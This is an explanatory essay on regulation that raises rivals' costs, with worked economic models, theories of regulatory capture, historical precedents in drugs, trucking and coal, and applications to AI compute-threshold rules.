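# Regulation that raises rivals' costs: economic theory, precedents from pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and banking, and AI compute rules

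## What it means for regulation to raise rivals' costs

In economics, raising rivals' costs means profiting by making it more expensive for competitors to produce or to enter the market. Regulation can have this effect even when it requires the same thing of every firm. Suppose a government requires each maker of a product to submit a safety filing that costs $5 million to prepare. The filing costs 50 cents per unit for a firm that sells 10 million units and $50 per unit for a firm that sells 100,000. If both firms charge $100 per unit, the filing takes 0.5% of the large firm's revenue and 50% of the small firm's.

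Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The predatory firm loses money first and profits only later, if at all. A competitor whose costs have risen cuts its output quickly, so the dominant firm can raise its price or market share at once, even if the competitor stays in the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Another, taken from the economist Oliver Williamson, is an industry-wide wage contract in American mining, which raised costs more for smaller firms because they relied more on labour and less on machines.

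### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

The $5 million filing burdens the small firm more per unit only because it is a fixed cost, meaning one that does not grow with output. A variable cost grows with each unit a firm makes. If the government instead charged an inspection fee of 50 cents a unit, the large firm would still pay $5 million, but the small one would pay only $50,000, and neither would gain an advantage per unit.

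Economists studying how firms raise rivals' costs long focused on variable costs, because these directly affect a firm's prices and output. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, argue that fixed costs deserve the same attention. A higher fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, but it can make staying in business not worthwhile. They show, in a wide range of models, that a firm can profit from an increase that raises its own fixed costs as much as its rivals', as long as the increase drives out a competitor or keeps one from entering.

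Some fixed costs are also sunk, which means a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market. An office for the compliance staff is a fixed cost, but the firm can sell the building. Nobody will buy a used safety filing. Before it files, a firm can avoid the $5 million by staying out; afterwards the money is gone and quitting saves none of it. A one-time filing therefore weighs mostly on firms that are still deciding whether to enter. An annual audit presses on the firms already there too, since they can stop paying for it by leaving. (The categories are less tidy in practice. As Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, points out, costs are rarely completely fixed or sunk forever.)

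Sunk costs matter for competition because without them a newcomer risks little. It could enter whenever prices rose above costs, take some of the profit, and leave with its investment intact once the established firms, or incumbents, cut their prices.

### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

In everyday language, the $5 million filing is a barrier to entry. Economists disagree about whether it is one because they use two definitions. Joe Bain, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, held that barriers exist to the extent that established firms can, in the long run, keep prices above the lowest average cost without drawing in new competitors. In 1968, George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a newcomer must bear and that firms already in the industry do not.

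A filing that every firm must pay for is not a barrier under Stigler's definition, however expensive it is, but it can be a high one under Bain's, as a small model of Schmalensee's shows. In the model, customers buy a quantity equal to 1 minus the price, production itself costs nothing, and each newcomer must sink a sum *F* to enter. If *N* newcomers join a single established firm, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, every firm earns 1/(*N*+2)² before paying *F*. The first newcomer can expect to earn 1/9, or about 0.11, so nobody enters if *F* is 0.12. The established firm keeps charging the monopoly price of 0.50, although its average cost is only 0.24 if it too once paid 0.12. If *F* is 0.10 instead, one newcomer enters and the price falls to about 0.33.

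The newcomer's decision doesn't depend on what, if anything, the established firm paid to enter. This is why Schmalensee finds Stigler's definition useless for predicting whether entry will lower prices, and why he thinks American antitrust practice has mostly followed Bain.

Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, describes a case he credits to Stigler. A government allows only 100 firms in an industry and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Anybody can buy one at the going price, and all the firms earn an ordinary return once they have paid for their licences. Under Stigler's definition, this is not a barrier to entry, even though the law caps the number of firms. Carlton thinks that refusing to call it a barrier badly misuses the language.

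The competition-law site CentroCompetencia notes a dispute over whether Stigler's definition covers costs that incumbents no longer pay or only costs that they never paid. If a new rule exempts products already on sale, the incumbents never bore the cost, and the rule is a barrier by Stigler's standard as well. If the incumbents all made their filings ten years ago, the rule is a barrier only if the definition includes costs they no longer pay. Bain's definition is more useful for asking whether a rule that binds everyone protects existing firms.

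Carlton also criticizes Bain, though more for his theory than his definition. Bain tended to assume that barriers determine the number of firms and that the number of firms determines the price. The second assumption can be wrong. Drawing on work by the economist John Sutton, Carlton explains that fierce competition can itself cause concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, because thin profits support fewer firms. Carlton compares a country where firms compete with one where they run a cartel that anyone may join. If entry has any fixed cost, the cartel country ends up with more firms and higher prices. So if an industry became more concentrated after a rule took effect, customers did not necessarily pay more.

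### Approval, disclosure and compute thresholds

The size of the fixed cost depends a good deal on the kind of rule. Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product until an authority permits it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating advanced AI this way, modeled on two US agencies: the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A drug company runs laboratory studies and then several phases of clinical trials, some with thousands of patients, and submits the results. Agency reviewers take six to ten months to decide. Until then, the company spends money without selling the drug, and the agency may reject it. A large firm can cover these costs with income from its other products, while a firm with a single product usually has to raise the money from investors.

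Disclosure regulation requires a firm to publish or report information but does not block the product, and it tends to be cheaper than regulation that does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that AI companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it adds little expense. That is plausible for a company with a safety-testing department, but a company without one would first have to set up testing to produce the information.

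Many AI rules use training compute to determine whom they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 10,000 chips a full year. Regulators like the measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. But training compute is an imprecise measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

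A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked, and observes that both ignore computation used after training, when a model answers questions. American states have since written their own thresholds.

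Compute thresholds complicate the example of the $5 million filing, because a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP leaves out developers who cannot afford a training run of that size. When it takes effect, such a rule may burden only the biggest firms, raising their own costs rather than their rivals'. Heim and Koessler count this among the advantages of compute thresholds, but they also warn that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed threshold will catch developers with fewer resources.

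Forecasts suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2027 ran from about 10 to about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. These are counts of models, and a single large laboratory may account for a dozen. But the developers of the 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI listed around the middle of 2025 already included Mistral, Inflection and Saudi Aramco, as well as Google and OpenAI.

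Lawmakers can raise the threshold as this happens. They can also add a revenue gate, which exempts developers whose revenue or spending is below a set amount. Bommasani and colleagues accept that such exemptions suit a law meant to protect start-ups, but caution against sorting AI developers by company size in general. A small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did.

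### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that regulation favours big companies may mean that a rule costs small firms proportionally more, that it leaves fewer firms in the market, or that incumbents sought it because of these effects. Those who have shown one of these claims to be true often talk as if the others were true as well.

Whether small firms pay proportionally more is mostly a matter of accounting. Researchers can find out from compliance budgets, staff hours and surveys, if these cover firms of different sizes. The main difficulty is estimating what a firm would have spent without the rule. If a company already tested its products before the law required it to, the law did not add the cost of those tests. Survey respondents may also overstate their costs because they want the rule repealed.

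A heavier burden does not necessarily put a firm out of business. If the small firm in the opening example clears $70 a unit before paying for its filing, it has $20 left afterwards and will probably stay open. If it clears only $40, it loses money and closes. To find out how a rule affected the number of firms in an industry, researchers need counts of firms, entries and exits before and after it took effect. They preferably also need a natural experiment, in which a change hits some firms or products but not similar ones, so that the two groups can be compared. Without a comparison, it is easy to blame the rule for changes that had another cause. For example, the most expensive AI training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million by 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and that increase would have reduced the number of competitors with or without regulation. A rule can also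 reduce the number of firms without burdening small ones more, as Carlton's 100 licences do if every firm needs just one and all firms are the same size.

The claim that incumbents sought the rule is about their conduct and motive. It is a claim of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Market data cannot establish this, because a firm may profit from a rule it never asked for or even fought. The evidence has to come from lobbying records, draft bills, internal documents and testimony. Public support for a rule is weak evidence, since a company that sincerely fears an accident and a company that wants fewer competitors might both endorse the same bill. Pressing for a provision that hurts rivals and does little for safety is stronger evidence. Hviid and Olczak cite a study by the economist Sharon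 Oster of American brand-name drug makers who lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage producers of cheaper generic copies.

By contrast, the American law that first made drug companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine followed a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress, which had already been discussing drug safety, passed the law the next year.

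A requirement like that can concentrate an industry and still be worth having. Salop and Scheffman treat profit for the dominant firm, injury to its rivals and harm to consumers as separate conditions, and a rule may meet the first two without the third. If buyers trust a product more because someone has tested it, they can be better off even at a higher price. More entry is also not always a gain, even in purely economic terms. In Schmalensee's model, when *F* is just low enough to admit one newcomer, consumers pay less, but total welfare (their gains plus the firms' profits) is lower than under monopoly because the newcomer's entry cost exceeds the value it adds. Concentration is a drawback to weigh against a rule's safety benefits, along with delay and paperwork. A toxicity test in 1937 would have cost a small manufacturer more per bottle than a large one, and might have led some small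 manufacturers to give up on new drugs, but it would also have kept the Massengill elixir off the shelves.

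## Theories of who gains from regulation and who asks for it

Economists long took for granted that governments regulate to protect people from the harm caused by market failures, and the American drug law of 1938 fits that account. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued instead that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He acknowledged exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them rare. The article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase never appears in it.

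### Why industries ask for control of entry

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter makers would like the state to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Money is less attractive than it sounds, because a subsidy draws in new firms that claim a share of it.

Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, give the example of a monopolist that makes two units for $2 each and sells them for $6 each, earning $8. Ten newcomers with the same costs then enter the market. If the government does nothing, competition lowers the price to $2 and the profit to zero. A subsidy of $1 per unit lowers the price to $1, and the monopolist still earns nothing. If the government buys some of the product, the newcomers supply the extra units. A legal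 minimum price of $6 preserves the $8 profit, but eleven firms now split it, at about 73 cents each. The monopolist keeps the full $8 only if the government blocks the newcomers from entering.

Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and regulators received thousands of new license applications.

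### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make opposing it worthwhile. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $2 and each firm gains $20 million. A customer would spend more than $2 worth of time and effort just finding out about the rule, and far more fighting it.

Stigler argued that elections make the imbalance worse. Travellers can act on a preference for trains over planes by buying a ticket, but voters choose only every few years, between whole packages of policies, and alongside many people who have no interest in the issue. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries will face ten well-funded opponents at the next election, and can't count on support from people who never noticed the money they saved. Political parties need votes and resources,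 and an industry can supply some of both. But it must first persuade its own members to pay for the lobbying, since each would rather let the others pay. Stigler thought this was easier in an industry with few firms, but called the idea a conjecture.

His statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where many farms had trucks, roads were good, and railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he tried to explain why some states licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations earlier than others did, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

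Stigler argued that small firms usually get more than their share of the benefits of regulation, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%. His theory explains why an industry might gain at the expense of its customers and of outsiders, but on its own it doesn't show that the biggest firms will use a rule against smaller ones already in the business.

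### Why producers rarely win everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalized Stigler's argument and found that it proved less than Stigler had claimed. In his model, a politician sets the price of a product to win the most support. Producers give more support when profits are higher, and consumers when the price is lower. The politician does best at the price where a slight increase would gain as much support from producers as it would lose from consumers.

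That price is below the one a monopolist would choose. In the market that Schmalensee used to illustrate barriers to entry, where the quantity customers buy is 1 minus the price and production costs nothing, a monopolist charges 0.50 and earns 0.25. If a politician lowers the price by 10%, to 0.45, the profit falls by only 1%, to 0.2475. Leaving the price at 0.50 would lose the customers' support and save the producer very little. Politicians can also treat members of the same group differently, and Peltzman showed that some producers may lose from a rule even when most gain.

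The model also implies that politicians have most to gain from regulating industries that are either close to monopoly or highly competitive. Where a few firms charge a price between the monopoly and competitive levels, that price is probably already near the political compromise. Peltzman thought this might explain why governments regulated both railways and taxis, though he admitted that it didn't explain why many competitive industries were unregulated.

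Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, modelled the contest between interest groups in 1983. The outcome in his model depends heavily on waste, meaning losses to one group that no other group gains. If a rule costs customers $100 million and gives producers $90 million, the two sides have similar amounts at stake. If it gives producers only $30 million, they have less reason to lobby for it, while customers have just as much reason to fight it. A rule that corrects a market failure has an advantage because it creates gains for its supporters to share. Becker could therefore explain both useful regulation and favours to the powerful as results of the same competition for influence.

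### Industries divided against themselves

Stigler and Peltzman wrote mostly about conflicts between producers and consumers, but a rule can also move money from some producers to others. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that firms may seek environmental rules for this reason. They also thought polluters could ally with the people who live with the pollution, because a limit on output gives the neighbours cleaner air and the producers a higher price.

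American coal is a well-known example. The economist Pashigian described how environmental rules set producers of high-sulphur coal against producers of low-sulphur coal, and small plants against large ones. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose strict standards on new sources of pollution. According to research that Rasmusen and Zupan cite, the standards held back new low-sulphur mines in the West, which helped the mines in the Midwest and East that produced dirtier, high-sulphur coal.

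Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, considered what happens if the firms that would gain from a rule must outbid the firms that would lose. A rule worth $50 million to large firms would then pass if it cost their rivals $40 million, but not if it cost them $60 million. This case is deliberately extreme. In practice, small rivals may be too scattered to raise $60 million, and companies that don't exist yet can't bid. That makes rules against future entrants easier to obtain than rules against existing competitors.

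### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day.

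The Baptists in this story are sincere, and they may not know that the bootleggers are on their side. The alliance is therefore not evidence that the campaigners are acting in bad faith or that the law is bad. Yandle thought profit-seekers do best when there is a real public concern to address. But the two groups don't want exactly the same law. Baptists would presumably be happy to punish people who buy alcohol on Sundays as well as those who sell it, while bootleggers would not want their customers arrested.

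Yandle also argued that clumsy rules can arise without lobbying by large firms, because regulators try to keep down their own costs. A uniform rule is easier to enforce, leaves less room for mistakes and looks fair. He described petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money. An agency might likewise demand the same $5 million safety filing from every firm simply because a single form is easier to administer.

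Peltzman admits that Stigler's theory does not account for campaign groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, according to a collection that the online publication ProMarket released for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article. He has since adopted a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can reduce competition, with drug approval and the 2010 bank rules as his examples.

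### What it takes to show capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) accept that industries sometimes capture their regulators, but argue that people allege capture far more often than they show it. They trace part of the problem to Stigler, who recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Every rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary doesn't show that the rule was meant to benefit them.

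In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it contains only one man's prediction. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states. They concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". Their statistics measured who bore the burden, and could not by themselves show why Congress or the agencies had placed it there.

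Carpenter and Moss set out three things that a claim of capture should establish:

1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong. For the safety filing, this might be that the tests should prevent more harm than they cost.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's. Perhaps the first draft covered every product, and the final rule exempted those already on sale.
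3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Letters in which established firms asked for the exemption would help, especially if the agency had planned to refuse it.

Profiting from a rule or having a motive to seek it is not enough to show that a firm brought the rule about. In the example, the agency might have exempted old products because it had too few staff to review them.

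Few cases come close to this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which a Justice Department official accused in 1975 of using its powers in the airlines' favour, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. They concede that their test will miss some real capture. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach doubts that any case would pass the test without controversy. Companies seldom write down that they want a safety rule to hurt a competitor. It seems sensible to use the standard as a list of what a complete case requires, and to state which parts the evidence covers.

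Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule would have brought the public $100 million in net benefits, and lobbying reduced this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying left the public $20 million worse off than with no rule, the capture would be strong. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, and only strong capture is a reason to repeal or replace it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is much less common.

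An industry can also capture regulation by weakening it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it fits the plausible cases of capture in recent decades better than Stigler's entry barriers do. Their possible example is two federal bank regulators that stopped states from applying state mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders in the 1990s and early 2000s. Firms should find it easier to unite behind weaker rules, which cut costs for all of them, than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others. Pressure can also come from outside the regulated industry. Ball (2025) worries in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry would lobby a central AI regulator to protect their own businesses from AI.

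### Telling capture from public-interest regulation

One can check whether a rule could have raised rivals' costs before asking about motives. If it could not, Salop and colleagues argue, there is no need to consider whether that was its purpose. If it could, three kinds of evidence can help identify the motive: who lobbied, whom the rule exempts, and how incumbents responded to the parts that would cost them money.

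If incumbents sought a rule to hold back competitors, one would expect them to have lobbied for it and smaller firms and would-be entrants to have opposed it. If the rule came from public concern, victims, scientists or campaigners would have pushed for it against the opposition of much of the industry, including its largest firms. Often both kinds of supporter back the same rule, as with the Sunday closing laws, and it then helps to know which of them asked for which clause.

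A rule's exemptions are often better evidence of its purpose than speeches are. A safety rule should exempt whatever poses little danger, while a rule designed to keep out competitors should exempt firms and products already on the market, however dangerous they are. Stigler found a blatant case in Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations made no difference to the damage a truck did to the road, but only trucks serving two or more competed with the railways. Other exemptions are harder to interpret. Lawmakers may exempt old factories because refitting them would cost more than building new ones to a higher standard. An exemption for small firms suggests that large firms did not write the rule, though it may reflect small firms' political strength more than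 safety, as with the oil quotas.

Incumbents' attitude to the costly parts of a rule is the hardest evidence to interpret. A company that fights the whole rule probably didn't seek it. One that praises the rule in public while trying to remove the audits and penalties may be after corrosive capture. If a company accepts the costs, a change to the rule could show whether it wants safety or fewer competitors. Suppose the government offered to pay for small firms' $5 million filings and kept the tests the same. An incumbent that wanted safe products might object to paying for its own filing but would still get the safety it asked for, while one that wanted fewer competitors would lose its reason to support the rule.

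Companies may also change their position on a rule once they have paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped calling for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust after meeting them, and inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may also survive because the public likes it, or because changing any American law is difficult. A company's silence is consistent with all of these explanations. Lobbying against a cheaper way for newcomers to meet the same standard would be much stronger evidence that the company wants to keep them out.

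## Models of how a firm profits when a rule raises its rivals' costs

Economists have modelled two ways in which a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. The rule may raise the cost of producing each unit, so that rivals produce less, or it may raise a fixed cost, so that a rival leaves the market or never enters it. The difference matters most when the rule raises every firm's costs by the same amount. A higher cost per unit then usually reduces the profits of the firm that sought the rule, while a higher fixed cost can increase them.

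### A dominant firm and its small rivals

Salop and Scheffman model an industry with one dominant firm and many small rivals. No rival is big enough to affect the price, so each keeps producing until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm works out how much the rivals would supply at each price and subtracts this from what customers would buy. The remainder, called residual demand, is what the dominant firm can sell at each price, and it chooses the price that earns it the most profit.

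If a rule makes extra units more expensive for rivals to produce, they supply less at every price, and the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. The firm gains if this price rises by more than its own average cost does, because it would then earn more even if it kept its output the same. It may earn still more by adjusting it.

Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and the rivals together supply *p* − 20. The dominant firm can make any quantity at a cost of 20 per unit. Its residual demand is 120 − 2*p*, so it earns (*p* − 20)(120 − 2*p*), which is largest at a price of 40. At that price, it sells 40 units and earns 800, and the rivals sell 20.

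A rule now adds *t* to the rivals' cost per unit and *s* to the dominant firm's. The rivals supply *p* − 20 − *t*, and residual demand becomes 120 + *t* − 2*p*. The dominant firm maximizes its profit by charging 40 + *t*/4 + *s*/2, and it earns 2(20 + *t*/4 − *s*/2)².

| | Price | Dominant firm's output | Rivals' output | Dominant firm's profit | Rivals' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 200 |
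| Rule costs rivals 8 and the dominant firm 2 | 43 | 42 | 15 | 882 | 112.50 |
| Rule costs everyone 8 | 46 | 36 | 18 | 648 | 162 |

In this market the dominant firm gains only if the rule raises its rivals' unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the rivals' unit cost goes up by 8 and the dominant firm still sells 40 units, it can charge 44, up from 40. The price rises by less than 8 because customers buy less as it goes up.

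The result therefore depends on how easily customers can do without the product. If they bought the same amount at any price, the dominant firm could raise its price by the full 8, and a rule that cost everyone 8 would leave its profit unchanged. If they would all switch to something else at any price above 40, the firm could not raise its price at all, and the rule could only lower its profit.

Market share is a poor measure of whether a firm profited from a rule. When the rule costs every firm 8, the dominant firm still has two-thirds of the market, but its profit falls by 19%. Salop and colleagues show that a firm's output and profit can move in opposite directions.

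### Raising the cost of the last units

The price depends on the cost of producing an extra unit, while a firm's profit depends on its average cost. An industry can therefore gain from a rule that affects these two costs differently, even if no firm has any power over the price.

Suppose an industry has modern plants that produce at a cost of 20 per unit and old plants that produce at 40, and customers need the output of both. The price is 40, because the old plants would otherwise shut down. A rule then adds 10 per unit to the old plants' costs and nothing to the modern plants' costs. If customers keep buying the same amount, the price rises to 50, and the modern plants earn 30 per unit instead of 20. The old plants make no profit before or after the rule, so their owners have little reason to fight it.

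The companies can gain even if each owns plants of both kinds and the rule raises nobody else's costs. The rule raises the price, which they could otherwise have done only by forming a cartel. A dominant firm cannot gain from an increase in its own costs alone, because it could already raise the price by producing less.

Salop and colleagues call keeping out newcomers a "better buy" for the dominant firm than restricting established rivals. The same extra output does the firm equal damage whether it comes from a newcomer or an established rival, but newcomers are less able and less willing to oppose a rule. Future entrants can't bid against it, and Salop and colleagues add that they have less to lose from it. An established rival has already sunk money into its factory and earns a return on it for as long as it keeps producing, so it will pay a good deal to defeat a rule that would shut it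 down. A newcomer still has to build the factory, so it loses much less if the rule makes the project unprofitable.

In the example with one dominant firm, one rule raises rivals' costs by 8 and the dominant firm's by 2. The dominant firm gains 82 from it, and the rivals lose 87.50. A regulator wholly under the dominant firm's control would adopt the rule. One that followed the higher bidder would narrowly reject it, and one that refused to impose losses on any producer would also reject it. Customers lose 175.50, but Salop and colleagues assume that they are too scattered to take part.

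### Why predatory pricing is harder

To shut out its rivals by price alone, the dominant firm in the example would have to charge 20, the price at which they supply nothing. Its own cost per unit is also 20, so it would sell 80 units and earn nothing, giving up 800 in profit per period. If the rivals left for good, it could charge 60 and earn 1,600 per period, but that price would give them a reason to return.

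The rivals can also see that the low price is costing the dominant firm a lot of money, and may wait for it to give up. Since the dominant firm sells more units than they do, it loses more from each price cut and needs larger reserves.

The rule that costs rivals 8 and the dominant firm 2 raises the dominant firm's profit by 82 immediately. The firm would want such a rule however its rivals responded, so they can't hope that it will back down. A law is also harder to reverse than a price cut. The 82 is much less than the 800 the firm would gain if predatory pricing worked, but the firm doesn't have to lose money first.

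Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, suspect that firms rarely rely on low prices alone. They mention the American telephone company AT&T, whose long-distance rivals accused it of setting predatory prices and of denying them equal access to its local network. The courts held it liable only for denying equal access.

### When rivals or customers gain

In a more general version of the model, from the same 1986 paper, a profitable rule does not always hurt the rivals or raise the price. Suppose customers buy 11 − *p* units at price *p*, the dominant firm has no production costs, and its rivals can make exactly one unit, also at no cost. The dominant firm charges 5 and earns 25. If a rule costs the rivals 4.90 per unit, the dominant firm can lower its price from 5 to just under 4.90, take the whole market and earn almost 30.

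Suppose instead that the rivals can make any quantity at a cost of 1 per unit. This keeps the price at 1, where the dominant firm sells 10 units and earns 10. A rule then makes each extra unit more expensive for the rivals than the one before, so at a price of *p* they supply only *p* − 1 units. The dominant firm raises its price to 3 and earns 18. The rivals' profit rises from 0 to 2, and customers pay three times as much per unit. Salop and Scheffman say that "collusive" would sometimes describe such conduct better than "predatory".

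These are special cases in which the rule changes both how much the rivals produce and how strongly they respond to the price. In the more ordinary example with a price of 40, the rule hurts both rivals and customers. But a rival's support for a rule does not prove the rule is harmless.

### Why an equal fixed cost can pay

A fixed cost such as the $5 million safety filing can help an incumbent only by making a rival leave or keeping one from entering. Hviid and Olczak work out when that benefit exceeds the incumbent's own extra cost. They start with identical firms that each pay a fixed cost *F*. Let π(*n*) be what each firm earns before paying *F* when *n* firms are in the market. Anyone may enter, so firms keep joining until the next one would not make a profit.

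1. If *n* firms are in the market and no other wants to join, *F* must be at least π(*n*+1). Each firm's profit after paying *F* is therefore at most π(*n*) − π(*n*+1).
2. A rule now raises everyone's fixed cost to π(*n*). With *n* firms in the market, each would earn exactly nothing, and Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm in this position leaves. Once one has left, each of the others earns π(*n*−1) − π(*n*).
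3. The survivors are sure to gain if π(*n*−1) − π(*n*) is larger than π(*n*) − π(*n*+1). In other words, losing one competitor must raise each firm's earnings by more than gaining one would lower them.

In most standard models of competition between a few firms, profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, meaning that each additional firm reduces it by less than the previous one did. An extra firm takes a share of the industry's profit and also shrinks that profit by pushing down the price. Both effects are large when a second firm joins a monopolist and small when a tenth joins nine others.

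Suppose, for example, that customers buy 13 − *p* units at price *p* and each unit costs 1 to make. The highest price anyone would pay is then 13, which is 12 above the unit cost. If each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given, each of *n* firms earns a profit of π(*n*) = 144/(*n*+1)².

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms in the market | Price | Profit per firm after the fixed cost |
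|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 4 | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 5.50 | 4 | 3.40 | 0.26 |
| 5.76 | 3 | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 8.50 | 3 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 9.00 | 2 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 16.00 | 1 | 7.00 | 20.00 |

When each firm has a fixed cost of 5, four firms make a profit of 0.76 each. A fifth firm would earn only 4 before paying its fixed cost, so it stays out. When the fixed cost rises to 5.76, one firm leaves, and the other three each make more than four times their earlier profit, even though they also pay the higher fixed cost.

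A rise in the fixed cost to 5.50 is too small to make any firm leave, so the price stays at 3.40 and every firm is 0.50 worse off. Incumbents only lose from a fixed cost that does not change the number of firms, so they have a good commercial reason to oppose it, even if it is a far larger share of sales for their small competitors.

The fixed cost can also rise too much for the surviving firms to benefit. At 8.50, only three firms remain, but each earns less than the original 0.76. When one firm leaves, the other three earn more than before only if the fixed cost stays below 8.24. An incumbent that could set the fixed cost would raise it to 16 and be the only firm left. An incumbent that can only support or oppose a regulator's proposal has to guess how many firms the proposal would remove.

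The rise to 5.76 costs customers 5.58, because they pay more and buy less. The remaining firms together gain more than this, partly because the industry pays three fixed costs instead of four, so the combined gains of firms and customers rise by 1.10. As in Schmalensee's model of entry, having fewer firms can hurt customers without reducing total welfare.

Hviid and Olczak conclude that governments should not assume firms want less red tape. A company that argues for expensive compliance procedures may look public-spirited because it seems to be arguing against its own interests, even though it expects to gain from having fewer competitors.

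### Who leaves, and who has to pay

The calculation assumes that the firm behind the rule stays in the market, but all four firms are identical, so any of them could be the one to leave. A firm willing to gamble might still want the rule. If it had a three-in-four chance of surviving, it would earn 2.43 on average, compared with a certain 0.76 if it did nothing. A cautious firm would want to know that another firm will be the one to leave.

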